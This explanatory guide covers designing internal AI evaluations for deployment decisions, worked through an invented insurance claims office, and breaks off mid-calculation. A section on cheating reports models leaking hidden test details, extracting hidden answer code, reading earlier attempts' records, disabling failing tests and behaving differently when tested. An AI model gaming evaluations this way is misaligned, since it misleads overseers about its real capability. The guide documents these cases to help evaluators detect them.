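# Building internal AI evaluations for deployment decisions and future models

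## What an AI evaluation measures

An AI evaluation is a test in which someone gives an AI system a task and a person or program grades the output. Developers run evaluations to track their own models' progress, and they publish many of the results. Companies and public bodies read those results when deciding what to buy. Some also build internal evaluations with tasks from their own files.

In *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025), OpenAI distinguishes "frontier evals", which its researchers use to compare models across whole fields, from "contextual evals", which its teams build for a single product or workflow. It acknowledges that frontier evals cannot reveal everything that matters for one workflow in one business. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, starts from the same premise and sets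 out a method for building assessments around an organisation's own objectives. There is no settled method yet, as OpenAI acknowledges.

### Models, harnesses, benchmarks and scores

A model is the trained network on its own. It takes in text, and often images, and puts out text. It cannot open a file, look anything up or recall yesterday's work unless other software does this for it. That software is called the harness, or "scaffold" in many papers. The harness assembles the text the model receives at each step, offers it tools such as file search, runs the tool calls the model writes, stores notes between steps and determines when to stop. A model and a harness together make a system, or an agent if the system works through many steps by itself. In *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, Hugging Face summarizes this as "Agent = Model + Harness" and notes that two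 products built on the same model can feel completely different to use.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading them. It is usually public, so that many people can run it on many systems. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 problems that people reported in popular Python software. The system has to repair the code, and it passes a task only if the tests that used to fail now succeed and no other test breaks. The score is the share of tasks it passes.

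The number of successes in an evaluation depends on what its makers accept as success. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) graded systems on workplace tasks with several parts, such as cleaning sales data. On its 274 general tasks, 51% of the runs earned at least four fifths of the credit and 26% earned all of it. An office that can use a nearly finished report would look at the first figure, while an office that needs a complete one would look at the second.

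Errors in the grader or the tasks can also distort a score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that randomness made other tasks impossible to reproduce exactly. With these problems fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%.

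*Why benchmarking is hard*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists the other things that affect a score: the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings, the harness, the computing environment, the scoring method, and the company that runs the model on its servers. Some of these hardly matter. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for one open model on a 198-question multiple-choice test, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain on so few questions. The harness matters far more in tests of agents. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

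The description should also include the date, even when the names of the harness and model stay the same. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), an analysis of the SWE-bench leaderboard, reports that one harness, which its makers entered three times with the same model, solved 198, 277 and 314 of 500 tasks. Makers keep revising a harness under the same name, and providers may also change how they serve a model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, therefore tells evaluators in its guide *Best Practice* (2026) to record the model version, the provider and every relevant setting with the result.

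A score describes a model in a configuration, on a set of tasks, at a date. People routinely leave out everything but the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) observes that readers take the same number as a fact about the model, the field's progress, or the agent, and argues that only the last reading is well defined. Its example is Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a related coding test, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own product, Claude Code.

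They also make a stronger claim, on thinner evidence, that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. They point out that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in the standard harness, while Opus 4.5's score changed by 9.5 points when its harness changed. But that compares six models of similar strength with one large change of harness. *Coding Agents Have Converged* estimates both effects together from leaderboard entries and finds a range of 37.6 points for harnesses and 47.9 for models. This supports only the milder claim, which is enough for a buyer, that the two effects are similar in size.

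Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out what this does to rankings. They took 30,859 test runs from 22 benchmarks and split the variation in results into parts: what comes from the model, from the task, from the harness, and from the fit between a particular model and a particular harness. Reliability is then a ratio:

reliability = S / (S + N)

S is the variance relevant to the question being asked, and N is the irrelevant variance that can change the ranking. A reliability value near 1 means that the ranking would hold up under fresh conditions of the same kind. When the question is which complete system is better, the fit between model and harness counts towards S, and reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99. If the question is instead which model is better regardless of harness, that fit counts towards N, and reliability fell to between 0.15 and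 0.84.

Adding tasks does little about this. It shrinks the part of N that comes from tasks, but the part that comes from model and harness shrinks only when evaluators try more harnesses, and nine of the benchmarks had runs from only two or three harnesses each. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even infinitely many more tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of the model ranking by at most about 0.10.

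These figures are somewhat reassuring for an organisation about to buy a complete system, because it has to compare complete systems. However, Hardy and colleagues caution that a result that carries over to new tasks like the benchmark's own may still not carry over to real work.

### An invented example: the claims office

In this invented example, assessors in an insurer's claims office check each customer's claim against the policy wording and decide whether the policy covers the loss. Each coverage assessment takes a person 60 minutes. The office is considering an AI system that would draft the assessment. An assessor would then spend 15 minutes reviewing the draft.

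The office has assembled 120 test tasks and run the best current system on them to see whether this could work. The system completes 54, or 45%. If the office goes ahead, the process will go live nine months after the test and stay in use for three years, so the last assessment would fall 45 months after the test.

The 45% was measured on one configuration, using those 120 tasks, in the month of the test, but the decision concerns assessments that nobody has seen yet, which will be done 9 to 45 months later by whatever version the office is using then.

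### Three gaps between a convenient test and a decision

**The tasks differ from the work.** MMLU-Pro, a popular benchmark of general knowledge, includes a question about the average cranial capacity of *Homo erectus* and another about the title of a 1979 live album by the band Cheap Trick. *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, an article in the newsletter One Useful Thing, finds no good account of what a correct answer to either would tell an employer. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. External validity is the degree to which results under test conditions carry over to ordinary ones. A high MMLU-Pro score may be valid evidence of broad knowledge without showing the claims office how well a model assesses coverage. The office has avoided the most obvious form of this problem by writing its own tasks, but its results may still not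 carry over if its 120 files are tidier than those customers send in.

**The version tested may differ from the version that could be used.** In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, the share of general tasks on which Z.ai's model GLM-5.3 earned full credit was 13.5 percentage points higher in the harness OpenCode than in the harness Codex. These were its best and worst harnesses of seven. Each combination had only one try at each task, so luck probably accounts for some of the gap. Even so, a manager who tried the model only in Codex would have underestimated what it could do. The claims office runs the same risk if its staff judge AI by a free chat window, which can differ in model, harness and spending limit from what the office could buy. The office could also overestimate a model if a supplier demonstrates a polished set-up that the office will not have in daily use.

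**The test date differs from the date of use.** According to Anthropic, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to more than 80% within a year. The tasks are public, so some of that rise may have occurred because the tasks or their answers were in the models' training data. The claims office's files are private, so it should not assume that scores on its own work will rise as fast, or that they will stay flat, as a plan that enters 45% for all three years does. Benchmarks also become less useful over time. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* says that most last a matter of months before the leading systems score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

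These errors can push a score in different directions. Tasks that are cleaner than the real work make a system look better than it will be in use, while having tested a weak version, or having tested long ago, usually makes it look worse. An office that knows its test has all these flaws cannot correct the score with a single adjustment, because it does not know which error is largest.

### Three questions that need different tests

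In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST recommends automated benchmarks to organisations that are short of time, expertise or money, but warns that they cannot meet every objective. Whether a benchmark is suitable depends largely on what the organisation wants to find out.

An evaluation may measure the best a system can do, in which case the tester tries to get the strongest performance out of the model with better prompts, more suitable tools, more compute or a different harness. Evaluators call this elicitation. For a fair comparison, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science would grade all models the same way but let the prompts vary, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model could do. Its guide also says testers must tune on one set of tasks and report results on another, or they will end up measuring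 how well they have fitted the prompts to the test. Without elicitation, a tester can miss a real improvement. Anthropic reports that Qodo, a company that sells code review, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because the company's tests allowed a single answer and missed gains on longer and more complex tasks. For the claims office, this kind of test would help sort the 66 failures into those a better set-up would fix and those beyond any current system.

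Predicting what the system will do as deployed requires a separate evaluation. The office has to test the exact model, harness, settings, spending limit and human checks it would use in practice, on ordinary files in the proportions in which they arrive, and include the failures in the results. OpenAI recommends a test environment that closely mirrors real conditions and warns against relying on a demonstration. Those conditions include the people who use the system. An assessor who has reviewed thirty sound drafts in a row may skim the next one, and an automated score of the drafts alone would not measure that. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that NIST's ARIA programme separates field tests with human users from tests of whether a system performs as advertised.

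Capability, which is what a system can do, also differs from propensity, which is how it tends to behave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that current methods do not measure either reliably, and that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. A high score on a test of a system's best performance therefore cannot replace a trial in the setup in which it will be used.

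Neither kind of test can establish what later systems will do, since those systems do not exist yet. Tests can only supply data for a forecast, in the form of dated results from successive systems on unchanged tasks, including tasks that no system can yet complete. Anthropic describes building product features that work "well enough" today as bets on what models will be able to do in a few months. It keeps tests with low pass rates for those features and reruns them when a new model comes out to see which bets paid off. The claims office can do the same with the 66 assessments that the best current system failed, provided that it does not discard them as too hard.

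## Choosing tasks from the organisation's own work

The meaning of the claims office's 45% score depends on how the office picked its 120 files. If the manager asked colleagues for good examples, the score measures performance on the claims they happened to remember. If someone copied the first 120 files in the archive, it may measure performance on a policy wording that the insurer no longer sells. To avoid both problems, the office can take these steps in order: state the decision, write down the conclusion that the score has to support, list the work, sample from the list, record how people do on the same files, and keep the files private.

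### The decision and the claim

The decision comes first because it determines which tasks are relevant. In the invented example, the decision is whether an AI system should draft the coverage assessments for household claims. Fraud investigations, telephone calls and the size of the payout are outside that decision, so files that test them do not belong in the suite (the collection of test tasks).

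Next, the office writes the claim as a sentence that could turn out to be false: "On household claims as they arrive in an ordinary month, this system writes a draft that an assessor can approve after a 15-minute review." It can then check whether passing each candidate task would be evidence for that sentence. An exam question on insurance law would be weak evidence, since assessors never answer one at work. Writing the sentence also settles some grading questions early. For example, a draft fails if it reaches the right decision but relies on the wrong clause, because it would need rewriting.

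Makers of published benchmarks often do this step badly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for construct validity. The reviewers started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, narrowed these to 522 using keywords and an AI model, and gave those to 29 experts, who discarded another 77. For each remaining benchmark, an expert recorded what it was supposed to measure, where its tasks came from, how its makers scored it and what they claimed based on the scores.

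Almost every paper had a weakness. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended. In 12.3% of cases the makers took all their tasks from readily available datasets, and in a further 27.0% they took some. Bean and colleagues give the example of a no-calculator maths exam. Its setters chose easy numbers, so a model's score would not predict how well it performs on larger ones. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

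The review covers conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The coding was also somewhat subjective. On 46 papers that the team reviewed twice, agreement corrected for chance averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The shares are therefore rough, but the faults would probably still appear common even if reviewers disagreed about many of the papers.

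From these findings Bean and colleagues drew up a checklist with eight parts. It asks a benchmark's makers to:

1. define what they want to measure;
2. measure that and nothing else;
3. choose tasks that represent the whole range;
4. acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse;
5. prepare for contamination, which means test material ending up in a model's training data;
6. use statistics to compare models;
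7. analyse the errors;
8. justify the claim that the test measures what it should.

An office can go through the same list before it picks any files. The second item is easy to overlook. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a structured output format, which can be difficult for a model to produce. If the claims office fails every draft that does not fit its standard form, it is testing form-filling as well as coverage. The results will be misleading if a clerk, rather than the deployed system, will fill in the form.

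### GDPval and the limits of borrowed tasks

Few benchmarks that an office could borrow are built from whole pieces of real work, but OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) comes close. *GDPval* covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total wages among those in which at least 60% of the work is digital, which gives 44 occupations in all. People recruited from these occupations, with at least four years' experience and 14 on average, turned their own work into tasks.

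Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product made by a professional. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times, and its author revised it between reviews. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI has published 220. To score a model, experts in the occupation pick the better of its output and the professional's, without being told which is which. Each comparison takes over an hour on average.

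The claims office could copy this method but could not rely on the score. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge (what experienced staff know but have never written down), personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. Coverage assessment can involve all four. Claims assessors are also not among the 44 occupations.

GDPval's prompts also contain the full context of the task, but customers' files often lack it, and part of the job in a claims office is noticing what a customer has failed to send. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

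GDPval scores have risen fast. In the first results, graders rated 47.6% of the outputs of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, as good as or better than the professional's work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' poster *GDPval* (2026) reported a top result of roughly 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* then listed 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

More recent figures answer a different question. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives ratings from GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which compares models with one another and not with professionals. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of d points corresponds to an expected share of wins of

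1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Artificial Analysis (2026) found GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so graders would prefer Sol's work in about 56% of pairings. Astra also took fewer steps per task, 24 compared with Sol's 45. On the November 2026 leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points, but Muse Wonder Full and Kimi K3.1 Pro were within ten points, well inside the margin of error. Artificial Analysis sets the scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1600 points, so Opus 5.5's score does not show how it compares with a person.

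Even the 84.9% figure measures only how often experts liked a model's work at least as much as one professional's, on fully specified tasks from other occupations. The claims office could not infer from it that assessors could approve 85% of its drafts.

### Listing the work and sampling from it

The office therefore needs to work from its own files. It can base its list on the claims log, which is more complete than anyone's memory. The list should record how often each type of claim arrives, how long it takes, which documents and software the assessor uses, and what a wrong decision costs if nobody catches it. The frequencies and costs in the invented example are as follows.

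| Type of claim (invented) | Share of assessments | Files among the 120 | Cost of an uncaught wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape of water | 40% | 48 | £900 |
| Theft | 25% | 30 | £1,200 |
| Storm and flood | 20% | 24 | £2,000 |
| Accidental damage | 10% | 12 | £600 |
| Liability for injured visitors | 5% | 6 | £40,000 |

The office drew files at random from each type, in proportion to that type's share of the work. The 120 files therefore resemble an ordinary month's work, and the 45% is an estimate for the work as a whole. Random draws also keep long and tedious files in the sample, which matters because the models in GDPval did best on tasks that take a professional under two hours and steadily worse as tasks got longer.

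Sampling by frequency alone would tell the office little about its most expensive mistakes. If wrong decisions were equally common in every type, the average one would cost

0.40 × £900 + 0.25 × £1,200 + 0.20 × £2,000 + 0.10 × £600 + 0.05 × £40,000 = £3,120

Liability claims account for £2,000 of that, or 64%, although they make up 5% of the files. The suite has only six liability files, and the system completed one. The office therefore draws another 24, and the system completes four of those.

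The office should not simply add these to the total. That would give 58 successes out of 144, or 40%, and the score would appear to have fallen by five points when only the mix of files had changed. It should instead weight each type by its share of the work:

overall success rate = sum over all types of (share of the work × success rate on that type)

The system completed 5 of 30 liability files (16.7%) and 53 of the 114 others (46.5%). The weighted average is 0.05 × 16.7% + 0.95 × 46.5% = 45%, as before. The office can now report 45% for the work as a whole and 17% for liability, and it may decide to leave liability claims to people however the overall figure changes.

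An average can hide dangerous failures in any field. A win rate, for example, counts every loss equally, however serious. When experts re-examined the GDPval tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its output acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated roughly 3% of the failures catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud.

Anthropic suggests that teams start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. That is good advice for a team still fixing a product, because early changes have large effects that even a small test can detect. But a suite drawn only from failures cannot show how often a system will succeed on ordinary work. The claims office can keep a set of tasks from past failures, as long as it scores them separately from ordinary work.

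Anthropic also recommends testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not. Its own team did this for web search, using some questions that needed a search and others that the model should answer from memory. The claims office needs enough rightly refused claims in its test set, because otherwise a system that approves nearly everything could score well.

### Human baselines

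The 60 minutes for an assessment and the 15 minutes for a review are human baselines, and the office should measure both on the files in the suite. Assessors who have not seen the claim before should work from the same documents as the system, while the claims software records the time. The office also needs to know how often a senior colleague would approve their assessments. If the rate is 90%, a system that reaches 90% matches the staff, and a target of 100% would hold the system to a higher standard than the people it assists.

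Anthropic's test of a good task is whether two experts would independently agree that an answer passes or fails. The office can find files that fail this test by having two assessors complete each one. If it threw out every file on which they disagreed, its suite would contain fewer ambiguous cases than its real work does. It can instead ask a senior assessor to settle the answer. Where the policy wording itself leaves the matter open, the correct answer is to refer the claim upwards, and the system should pass only if it does so.

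Review time is as important as working time. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how long a task takes if an expert tries a model once, checks the result and redoes the work if it is not good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task without the model and 109 minutes to review the model's work. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than the experts, but its work beat the professional's on 39.0% of tasks. Because experts had to review every result and do the remaining tasks themselves, the whole process was only 1.12 times faster than working without the model. GPT-4o's work beat the professional's on 12.5% of tasks, which made the process slower than working without a model.

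These results depend on H, which the task authors reported themselves, although other experts checked their reports. The paper also gives the average for the same 220 tasks as 404 minutes (about 6.7 hours) in the cost analysis but 9.49 hours in the summary of task characteristics. A savings estimate based on such figures could be far off. The claims office can avoid this by timing its assessors.

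### Why the files must be recent

A random sample of old files can still mislead, because the work changes. The insurer rewrites its policies, and customers claim for things that hardly anyone owned ten years ago. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) measured how much such changes affect test scores in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. They ran 19 open models on 12 datasets of dated items, including patents to classify, legal citations to match and biomedical questions to answer. They sorted each model's results by item date, then tried to predict its score in the next period from its earlier scores.

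Thomas and colleagues compared two ways of predicting a model's score. One used its average over all past periods, which is in effect what an undated benchmark score provides. The other used its score in the latest period alone. They measured the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between predicted and actual scores. Using the latest year instead of the historical average cut the error by about a third, and using the latest month cut it by about a fifth. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test that keeps adding new problems, the reduction was 45.1%.

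Suppose a model scores 60%, 57%, 54% and 51% on items from four successive years, and 49% on items from the fifth. Using the average of the first four years, 55.5%, to predict the fifth-year score gives an error of 6.5 points, while using the fourth-year score gives an error of 2.

The drift can go in either direction. On newer items, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Luna did worse at predicting scientific citations but better at answering questions about the news. An office therefore cannot correct an old test's scores by subtracting a few points.

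Recent data are less useful for choosing between models. Relying on the latest month's data did not improve the monthly choice, because much of the drift affected all the models together and left their ranking unchanged. But over yearly periods, methods that took dates into account roughly halved the share of choices that lost more than two points of accuracy.

Thomas and colleagues kept each model fixed and changed the data, so their results help predict how today's model will do on next year's claims, but not what next year's models will be able to do. Most of the datasets consist of short questions or labelling tasks, so the gain may differ in size for an hour's work on a claim.

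In the invented example, the office draws its files from the last twelve months. A shorter period would fit the finding better, but it could miss the winter storms. The office leaves out claims under policy wordings the insurer has withdrawn. For liability claims, it also uses some older files, because many recent claims are still in dispute and have no settled answer. It records the date of every file so it can later see whether the system does better or worse on the newer ones.

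### Keeping the files private

Bean and colleagues consider contamination of benchmarks likely even if developers act in good faith. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* suggests how large the effect could be. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that the models might already have been exposed to these flaws, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. Exposure may not explain the whole drop, since the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. Still, Astra's perfect score on old public tasks was a poor predictor of its performance on new ones.

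The claims office's files have never been public, but staff could leak them by pasting them into a free chat window or sending them to a supplier for a demonstration. The office should run its tests only through a service whose contract forbids training on customers' inputs and limits how long the provider keeps them. OpenAI, for instance, supports "zero data retention" for eligible customers who use Astra through its programming interface. The correct answers should stay on the office's own computers, since the tests can be run without sending them to the provider.

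Bean and colleagues also advise keeping back some tasks for later use. In their discussion of one maths benchmark, they recommend adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that can be used to check later whether a model was trained on the files.

Answers can also leak, less obviously, from the office's own records. Anthropic found that in some internal tests Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the saved history of earlier attempts. The claims office is testing on closed claims, so a system with access to the archive might find the assessor's decision letter. The office has to give the system a copy of the records as they stood on the day the claim arrived.

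Replacing customers' personal details with invented ones that stay the same throughout the file is better than blacking them out. Blacking out every name and address would make it hard to tell the policyholder from the neighbour whose pipe burst.

### Tasks that no system can do yet

If the best current system could complete all 120 files, the office couldn't use them to tell whether the next system was better. Systems could reach that point sooner than the office's planners expect. The top score on GDPval rose from 47.6% to 84.9% in less than a year, and the office's plan runs for 45 months after the test.

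Anthropic reruns tests with low pass rates, which leave room for improvement, on each new model. It calls these capability tests and keeps them separate from regression tests, which check whether the system can still do what it used to do. Pass rates on regression tests should stay near 100%, so that any drop is a warning. Once a system passes a capability test consistently, the task can move to the regression suite.

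In the claims office, the 66 failures are the start of a capability suite. The 54 successes could become a regression suite, but some may have been lucky. The office should run them several times and keep only those the system passes every time. It can then rerun this suite whenever the provider changes something. To measure the overall success rate, it still needs all 120 files, because leaving out the easy ones would make the system look worse than it is.

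Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, recommends keeping an "impossibility list" of things AI cannot yet do and retrying them when a new model comes out. The claims office could keep such a list for work it has not considered handing over, such as taking a claim from the first telephone call to the final letter, or sorting out a flood that involves three insurers. These tasks should stay outside the 120 because they are not part of the decision about coverage assessments, but they can show when the office could consider using AI for more than those assessments.

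A task that no system passes may also be broken. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task or the grader is usually at fault. It recommends writing a reference solution, a known correct answer that passes the grading. For each of the 66 failures, the claims office should check that an assessor can reach the right answer from the documents the system received. If a page is missing from the scan, the file will stay "unsolved" for the next three years, and the office will learn nothing about AI from it.

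### The objection that a private suite is narrow and nobody can check it

A suite of 120 files from one insurer would be a poor basis for judging whether one model is better than another in general. The office is using it only to judge performance on its own coverage assessments, and for that purpose a narrow suite is an advantage. Bean and colleagues point out that a small, well-sampled dataset can have higher construct validity than a larger one. But the office must not apply the result to other kinds of claim, because passing on household claims is little evidence that a system can handle motor claims, even in the same office. A sceptic could also object that nobody outside can repeat the test.

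The second complaint is harder to answer because a project team that wants the system to succeed can choose easy files or grade generously, and no outsider will notice if the test is private. Publishing the files would expose the test and the customers, but the office can still let others check the work. It can set the sampling rule in writing before anyone sees a result and have a colleague from outside the project draw the files. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement could then rerun the test.

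Artificial Analysis already runs an evaluation of this kind on 120 private legal tasks belonging to Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, so the published scores don't come from Harvey itself.

The office can also run the same system on a related public benchmark. Artificial Analysis lists one from Wisedocs that tests how well models piece together long medical records, as claims professionals do when reviewing insurance cases. If one system is clearly better on the public test but clearly worse on the office's own files, the office should find out why before trusting either result. This only partly answers the objection, because another insurer or a regulator would still have to take the 45% partly on trust, and should give it less weight than the office does.

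## Grading the work and counting the results

The claims office's score of 54 out of 120 also depends on who graded the drafts and by what rule. A lenient grader might pass 65 of the same drafts and a strict one 40. Even with perfect grading, a different 120 files, or a second run on the same files, would probably give a different score. The office needs to know roughly how large these effects are before it compares two systems or uses the 45% success rate in a plan.

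### Four ways to grade a draft

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Cost to the claims office (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | A wrong decision or clause number | Poor reasoning; good answers in an unexpected form | Almost nothing once someone has written it |
| Expert with a rubric | Errors of substance, including unsound reasoning | Faults that the rubric leaves out | 15 minutes a draft, or 30 hours for 120 |
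| Blind expert comparison | Differences in quality that no rubric lists | Whether either draft is good enough to use | At least 30 minutes a pair |
| Model judge | Many of the errors an expert would find | Errors that the judging model makes too | Pennies a draft, plus expert time to validate it |

An automatic check is a program that compares the output with a stored answer. Anthropic recommends such checks wherever possible, model judges where a task needs more flexibility, and people mainly to validate the other graders. It also advises grading what an agent produced rather than the steps it took, because agents often find valid routes the test's designers did not expect. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automation can push evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can score easily. For example, a check on the clause number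 is easy to write, but the office wants to know whether an assessor could approve the draft.

A rubric is a written list of criteria. The office's rubric might require a draft to reach the right decision, rely on the right clause, state only facts in the file, and identify any missing document the decision depends on. Anthropic suggests partial credit for tasks with several parts, and the office should keep the separate marks because they show what needs fixing. But only drafts that meet every criterion should count toward the 45%.

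OpenAI graded GDPval by blind comparison, in which an expert picks the better of two unlabelled pieces of work. The expert can consider qualities that nobody thought to write down, such as a clear explanation of why the policy excludes a loss. However, the better of two drafts may still be unusable, so comparisons alone cannot supply a pass rate. The source of the work is also hard to hide. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but Grok occasionally gave its own name. They acknowledge that experts may also have recognised OpenAI's models by their em dashes and Claude by its first-person phrasing.

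A model judge is an AI model that grades a draft against a rubric. Anthropic advises grading each criterion in a separate call and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. A judge can grade thousands of drafts overnight, but it may misread a clause the same way as the system that wrote the draft. The office should therefore use a different model as the judge, and it still has to check the judge's verdicts against its experts' verdicts.

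### Code that passed its tests but not its reviewers

SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to grade each repair. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, studied whether the people who maintain the software would accept those repairs. It recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 software projects and gave them 296 repairs by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each repair. They either accepted it or asked for changes and gave their main reason.

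Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its repairs accepted would score 50%. The adjusted rate was still 24.2 percentage points below the automated score on average, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the repairs that pass the tests, even allowing for inconsistent reviewing.

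Some of the rejected repairs were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the software, or did not fix the reported problem even though they passed the tests. Repairs that failed the tests were rarely valid. The maintainers also reviewed 31 such repairs, covering 27 reported problems, and found a valid repair for only one of those problems.

The models had one attempt each and, unlike human programmers, could not respond to comments. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the faults, and it does not claim that the models are incapable of acceptable work. Newer models may also do better. Acceptance by maintainers rose more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 points a year. When METR kept only models that had led the field at release, that difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, so the evidence for slower growth is too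 weak to use in a forecast. The difference between acceptance and test scores at a given time is much better established, and it appeared in all three projects.

The claims office would have the same problem if it graded drafts only by decision and clause number. It can copy METR's remedy by mixing assessors' own past work, unlabelled, into the drafts that senior colleagues grade. If the senior colleagues approve 90% of the assessors' work and 45% of the system's, the system reaches half the human rate. The office should use that adjusted figure to compare the system with its staff. It should plan its workload with the unadjusted 45%, because a rejected draft takes up staff time even when the reviewer was too strict.

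### Cheating, and why someone must read the transcripts

A system can also pass a test without doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR says a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed details of the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

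The result depended mostly on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. It can also bias a score upwards, because if a system cheats mostly on tasks it could not complete honestly, dropping those attempts makes the test easier. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

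Suppose that in six of the claims office's 54 passes, the system relied on a decision letter left in the file by mistake. Counting those six as failures would give 48 out of 120, or 40%. Leaving them out would give 48 out of 114, or 42%, and counting them as successes would give 54 out of 120, or 45%. The office should report 40% until it can remove the letters and rerun those six files. New claims will not include a decision letter, so a pass that relied on one is no evidence of how the system would handle them.

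The office has to read transcripts to find such cases, because scores would not reveal them. A transcript is a complete record of what the system read, wrote and did during a run. The International Network's guide lists other shortcuts to look for, including searching for the answers online and switching off tests that fail. It also warns that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests they are being tested. A policyholder called "Test Customer 7" could have that effect.

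Transcripts can also show that a grader failed a model unfairly. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task on which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure. Anthropic also reports that some of METR's tasks once told models to reach a certain score, while the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

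The office can read all 120 transcripts from a single run. If there are several hundred, it can read a random sample and use a model to scan the rest, as long as people also check some of the model's findings. Even if someone reads 30 randomly chosen passes and finds no cheating, as many as about 10% of all passes could still involve it.

### Validating a model judge

In the invented example, senior assessors grade all 120 drafts and pass 54. A model judge then grades the same drafts with the same rubric.

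| Invented results | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 48 | 6 | 54 |
| Experts fail | 12 | 54 | 66 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 120 |

The judge and the experts agree on 48 + 54 = 102 drafts, or 85%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. The experts pass 45% of the drafts and the judge passes 50%, so if the two sets of verdicts had nothing to do with each other, they would still match on

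0.45 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.50

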